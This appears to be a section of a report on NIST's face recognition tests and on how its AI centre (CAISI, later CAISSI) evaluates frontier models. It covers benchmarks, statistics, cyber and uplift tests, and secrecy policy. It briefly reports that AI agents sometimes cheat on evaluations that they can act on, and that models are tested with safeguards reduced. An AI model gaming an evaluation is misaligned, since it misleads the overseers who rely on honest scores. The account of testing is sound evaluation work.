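The trade press reported the largest figure, as in American Security Today's *NIST Shows 20x Advance in Face Recognition Software’s Capabilities*. That figure applies to searches in which an investigator looks through a list of candidates. Systems that have to raise an alarm by themselves improved only sixfold. With 12 million people in the database, Microsoft's best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches, but it missed the right person in 15.8% at the strict threshold. Other developers' algorithms did much worse, and in some conditions error rates ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%.

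### What the tests caused

Phillips and colleagues call the government's evaluations and challenge problems a key factor in the progress up to 2006. They are not neutral, since they ran those programmes, but the claim is plausible because the programmes also gave researchers large collections of face images.

The gains after 2013 had a different main cause. Grother and colleagues attribute them to developers replacing their old methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from very large sets of labelled pictures. Industry and universities had developed these networks for many purposes, and pictures from the web and faster processors made it practical to train them on faces. NIST was also testing between 2010 and 2013, but its results show that the developer NEC reduced its failed searches by only about 30% in that period, and the other active developers reduced theirs by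 around 10%. Regular testing alone therefore cannot explain a twentyfold improvement in the next five years.

Testing may still have helped the new methods spread. By 2018, at least 28 developers had outperformed the best algorithm of 2013. Some developers cut their failures by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018, after NIST had sent them feedback on the first round, though it is not known how much they would have improved without it.

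### The demographic report

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published NISTIR 8280, the first large test of face recognition software for demographic differentials, meaning differences in error rate between groups under the same algorithm and threshold. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. Many people already believed that face recognition worked badly on black women, and they often cited two MIT studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a picture, which is a different task from recognising the person.

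The pictures came from arrests, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the arrest records stated race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead, and only for people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

The largest differences were in false match rates, which often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, the rates were usually highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the arrest photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, and black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

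One of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, shows the size of the effect. The researchers set its threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons between randomly paired arrest photographs. When they then compared people of the same sex and country of birth, the false-match rate was about 1 in 22,000 for people born in Poland and 1 in 420 for people born in Vietnam.

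Several algorithms developed in China did not follow this pattern. They had low false-match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. The most likely reason is that their developers trained them on more East Asian faces. If so, much of the difference between groups comes from the training images, and developers could reduce it. NIST did not have the training data and did not try to establish causes.

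False non-matches varied much less, usually by a factor below 3, and the pattern depended on the algorithm and the pictures. Black people had the lowest rates in the arrest photographs, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the border photographs. Lighting may explain the difference, since police photographers follow standards designed for both dark and light skin, while border officers take pictures quickly in whatever light is available. The 2019 report cautions that the result for arrest photographs might instead reflect the time between a person's two pictures, because ageing causes many false non-matches.

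Two choices of method revealed the differences in false-match rates between groups. The first was to apply one threshold to everyone, as real systems almost always do. Many academic studies had instead given each group its own threshold, chosen to produce the same false-match rate, which hid the differences. The second was to pair impostors with people of the same age, sex and country. Testers had tended to pair them at random, so many comparisons were between, say, a young man and an old woman. Matching the pairs raised false-match rates more than tenfold. It is also more realistic, because anyone using a stolen passport will look for one whose owner resembles them.

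### From one comparison to a search

Small false-match rates add up in a search. Suppose a system compares a stranger's picture with 10,000 faces, one at a time, and its false-match rate is one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

For a group with a false-match rate 100 times higher, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

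As a shortcut, NIST multiplies the false-match rate by the number of faces. This works while the product is small, but in the second case it would give 100%.

Some search algorithms do not follow this formula. Grother and colleagues found that the false-alarm rates of algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks hardly depended on the size of the database. Differences in false alarms between demographic groups were too small to detect.

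A search algorithm can do this because it compares a picture with the whole database. Phillips and colleagues describe a known technique that takes all the similarity scores for a picture, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If software rates all the faces of one group as rather similar, a picture of someone from that group will get high scores throughout, and subtracting the mean removes part of the excess. A one-to-one system compares only two pictures, so it has no other scores to use for this adjustment.

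Most search algorithms did show differences. In the arrest photographs, false alarms were commonly about ten times as frequent for black women as for black men at the same threshold.

### Two readings of the same report

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union responded that government scientists had now confirmed the technology was flawed and biased, and that a single false match could lead to a missed flight or a false arrest. He also said that accuracy was only one concern, because a system without errors would make it easier to follow people suspected of nothing.

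Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in the title of a paper that the critics were wrong and that the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist" (cited in Security Industry Association, 2020). They had some support from NIST, which stated in its summary that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate (quoted in Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*).

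The defenders' case is good for searches, where several leading algorithms had no measurable difference in false alarms. It is weaker for verification, since the Imperial College algorithm was among the more accurate and still had a fiftyfold difference between countries. And the best algorithms help only the people whose police force or border agency has bought them. Grother and colleagues refused to average their results across algorithms for a similar reason, saying that would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They told system owners to know their own algorithm and, ideally, to test it on their own pictures.

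### Masks and police searches

During the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST tested how masks affect face recognition. For NISTIR 8311, published in July 2020, it drew masks digitally onto photographs and ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of masked ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50% of masked faces. Drawn masks do not move or crease like real ones, so the masked figures are approximate. In 2023 NIST split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which continued the tests of identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which took over related tasks such as estimating age and judging picture quality.

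Police searches differ from most of these tests because they may compare a frame from a security camera with a posed arrest photograph. The 2018 test included some faces from surveillance-style video, but the demographic report used none, so its figures do not cover such searches. The stored photograph may also be years old, which makes errors more common. Grother and colleagues found that Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches when the pictures were two years apart and 1.6% when they were 18 years apart. For an algorithm from Rank One, the figures were 2.1% and 15.4%.

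Investigators also often set no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the person they want is not in the database. In that case the search produces a false alarm, which a human reviewer has to notice. Studies NIST cites found that people are often poor at this, but its face tests do not measure how well reviewers do it or how likely officers are to trust a result. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search with a still from a shop's security camera produced his driving licence photograph.

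### A ranking without a pass mark

NIST does not certify face recognition software. Its reports, such as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (2018), carry a notice that naming a product does not imply a recommendation. According to the 2019 report, no one had formally specified how large a demographic differential is tolerable in any use of biometrics. But in their 2018 report on searches, Grother and colleagues advised users to prefer the most accurate algorithm, other things being equal, and wrote that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed".

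A Virginia law of 2022 uses NIST's results as a pass mark. Police may use only algorithms that have reached at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset in a NIST face recognition report, with minimal variation between demographic groups. But a true-positive rate means little without the match threshold. In the search of 12 million people, Microsoft's algorithm would pass if the correct person only had to be ranked first, but would fail at the strict threshold. The prototypes that developers submit to NIST may also differ from the products they sell.

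Public rankings influence what developers work on. Since 2017, NIST had been sending developers demographic results for their one-to-one algorithms, hoping they would reduce the differences between groups. Grother and colleagues conceded that developers' main incentive in the tests was still to lower the overall false non-match rate, and planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that rewards similar false-match rates for all groups.

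## How NIST's AI centre tests frontier models and what it took from the older tests

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing and said it would remain within NIST.

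CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its latest name, after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated since, traces the government's new term for AI to that order. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.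 No law sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can change them at will.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The evaluators ran DeepSeek on cloud processors with the settings its developer recommends, and reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check for configuration errors.

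| Benchmark and task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench: rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience: olympiad and research problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
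| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024: contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025: contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

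p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are only 51 points apart. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points, so the test does not clearly separate them.

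By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of that disagreement comes from three benchmarks. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but is ahead or within five points on the other six. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders can have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used. This looks like the old problem of developers tuning to familiar test data. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 16 on PortBench. But the two tests involve different kinds of programming work, and V4 Pro may be worse at the kind in PortBench.

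CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, so it did not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly. It gives five subject areas equal weight. Among the nine benchmarks, the hacking challenges and the puzzles each make up a whole area, so each counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. DeepSeek's 32% for hacking is partly an estimate, because CAISI used only some of the model's results and filled in the rest statistically. "Eight months behind" is a fair summary of these tests, but a different weighting could change the gap by some months.

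### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

TREC's researchers asked whether a different set of fifty topics would have changed their rankings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) raises the same problem for language models. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

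Suppose a model answers 80% of 198 questions correctly, the number in GPQA-Diamond, and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with no uncertainty at all. To estimate how it would do on similar questions, an evaluator has to treat the 198 as a sample. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions:

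√(0.80 × 0.20) / √198 = 0.4 / 14.07 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, either way, so the model's generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4 ± 2.1. Those margins match one standard error under the same formula with 198 questions, so the 95% intervals are almost twice as wide, and the one-point difference is too small to distinguish the two models.

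Running each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the logic tasks, models' answers to the same question varied more, so repetition makes the estimate more precise. On the table tasks, more of the variation was between questions, so only adding questions would help.

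Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In their trial with 22 models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. One is that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which is hard to justify for any benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains questions chosen because experts answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong, rather than a random sample of graduate science questions. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy therefore applies only to questions selected in that way.

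### What came from NIST and what came from elsewhere

AI 800-3 is one of the firmest links between the AI centre and NIST's older work, because CAISI produced it with the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which runs TREC and the face recognition tests. It also has the same kind of disclaimer about named products as the face recognition reports. Elham Tabassi is another link. She had worked at NIST on measuring the quality of fingerprint images, and became AISI's first chief technology officer in 2024.

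Some other apparent links between the older tests and CAISI are in fact links to ITL. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) presents CAISI and ITL as separate programmes. Mark Przybocki, who had worked on the speaker and translation tests, represents ITL's AI work in the slides as head of its Information Access Division.

The new programme most like the face tests also belongs to ITL. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer models and NIST runs them on sequestered data. Outside researchers may contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can see, and they learn how leading models perform. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* calls the programme the latest in ITL's "portfolio of evaluations", which explicitly places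 it in the line of ITL's earlier tests. But AITE does not test for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI does not run it.

NIST now also helps organisations design their own tests, alongside ITL's tradition of setting one task for everybody. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced AI 200-2, a draft that takes organisations through four stages of designing a test for their own needs. Two organisations that follow it could get results that can't be compared with each other.

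CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is weaker evidence that CAISI drew on NIST's older tests than one might expect from its NIST number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* credits CAISI's experience of testing models with American AI companies, and then "ongoing measurement science research at NIST and beyond". That phrase could include TREC, but it is too vague to tell.

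Much of CAISI's practice came from outside. Paul Christiano, AISI's first head of AI safety, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team became the evaluation group METR. METR is now one of the partners that give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. To test AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), CAISI uses Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI developed two of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation, including one on which its own GPT-5.5 came first by five points. New York University researchers and the ARC Prize Foundation supplied two more. CAISI assembled the other five, but took the hacking challenges from an Arizona State University platform and the mathematics problems from student contests.

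The record suggests that the centre took only a modest amount from NIST's older tests. NIST housed the centre, supplied at least one senior technical leader and helped with statistics, but most of the tests came from AI companies, universities and safety researchers. Both CAISI and the face recognition programme keep test data private, but machine learning researchers do that too, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that CAISI took the practice from NIST's earlier work.

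| | TREC | Face recognition tests | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any research group | Any developer | American developers by agreement; CAISI chooses open-weight models itself |
| Who holds the data | NIST sends documents and topics to participants | NIST, which never releases the test pictures | Partly public, partly private to CAISI or its partners |
| Ground truth | Assessors' judgments of relevance | Identities in government files | Known answers, software checks and sometimes grading by another model |
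| Are results published? | Yes, with limits on advertising | Yes, with developers named | Reports on several Chinese models; few on American ones |
| Can the system act on the test itself? | No | No | Yes, and agents sometimes cheat |

Unlike a search engine or a face recognition algorithm, an agent works inside a computer environment that it can change. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* acknowledges that models can cheat on such evaluations. Because a high score is not enough by itself, CAISI also examines records of what the agent did, partly with AI tools.

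CAISI's control over private data also depends on the model. It can run open-weight models on its own cloud servers, much as NIST runs face algorithms. But in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so it had to send the test questions outside its own servers.

### Dangerous capabilities and the missing answer key

More basically, face recognition may be a poor precedent because its tests can be checked against government files that record whether two photographs show the same person. No such record exists for whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and nobody can responsibly follow them to find out. CAISI's private biology benchmark measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a model that produced detailed nonsense would look as dangerous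 as one that produced a usable method.

The objection is much weaker for hacking, where software can check whether an attack succeeded. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

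Another test simulated a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. The ground truth is reliable, but the network had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty. A success therefore shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected network, but not that it can attack a well-defended company.

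Even with good ground truth, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Face algorithms run through a fixed interface, but a language model's score depends on how the tester prompts it. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a special prompt from its developer. On ExploitBench, it scored 24% in the joint report but 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9, in CAISI's own report six days earlier. That difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and probably arose because some part of the setup or scoring changed.

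For chemistry and biology, experts can write private questions about single steps of dangerous work, each with a known answer. This restores an answer key, but a person who knows every step may still fail in a laboratory. Human uplift studies address that problem by giving some people access to a model and comparing how well people with and without access do a task. The task has to be a harmless substitute for the real one. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on SP 2400-801, draft guidance for such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the guidance.

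Uplift studies need many participants. If 20% of 50 people succeed without a model and 30% of another 50 succeed with one, the 95% margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 140 people in each group. NIST could run more comparisons in its face tests, but researchers running an uplift study have to recruit and train people.

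### Classified tests and public reports

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which AI systems have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security as responsible, acting partly through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST has only a consulting role, according to Minto's *Frontier Models, Forward Deployed*, a technology contractor's blog post. Developers may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release.

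That month the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter. Senator Budd's office (2026) defended CAISI as a trusted resource for American developers and praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

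Testers can keep their tasks secret and still publish the scores, except where a score itself would help an attacker. In its face recognition tests, NIST kept the pictures secret for years while publishing every developer's error rates. There are serious reasons for secrecy, though. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to decide which model to use and for what, and published tasks can end up in the next model's training data. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model if its weaknesses stay confidential.

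Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities. The agencies that took over the classified work may be slow to close that gap. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

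NIST still published some of the centre's work after the pause began. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint report on Kimi K3 six days later. NIST's list of the centre's news also includes the November draft on uplift and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, though the centre has not recently published a report devoted to an American model.

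CAISI publishes results for American models only as comparisons for Chinese ones. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with some of its safeguards switched off. Even before the order, CAISI had not published most of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this could alter or mute its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and influence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now gives the centre the tasks of leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In its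 older tests, NIST ranked companies from many countries without being responsible for any country's lead.
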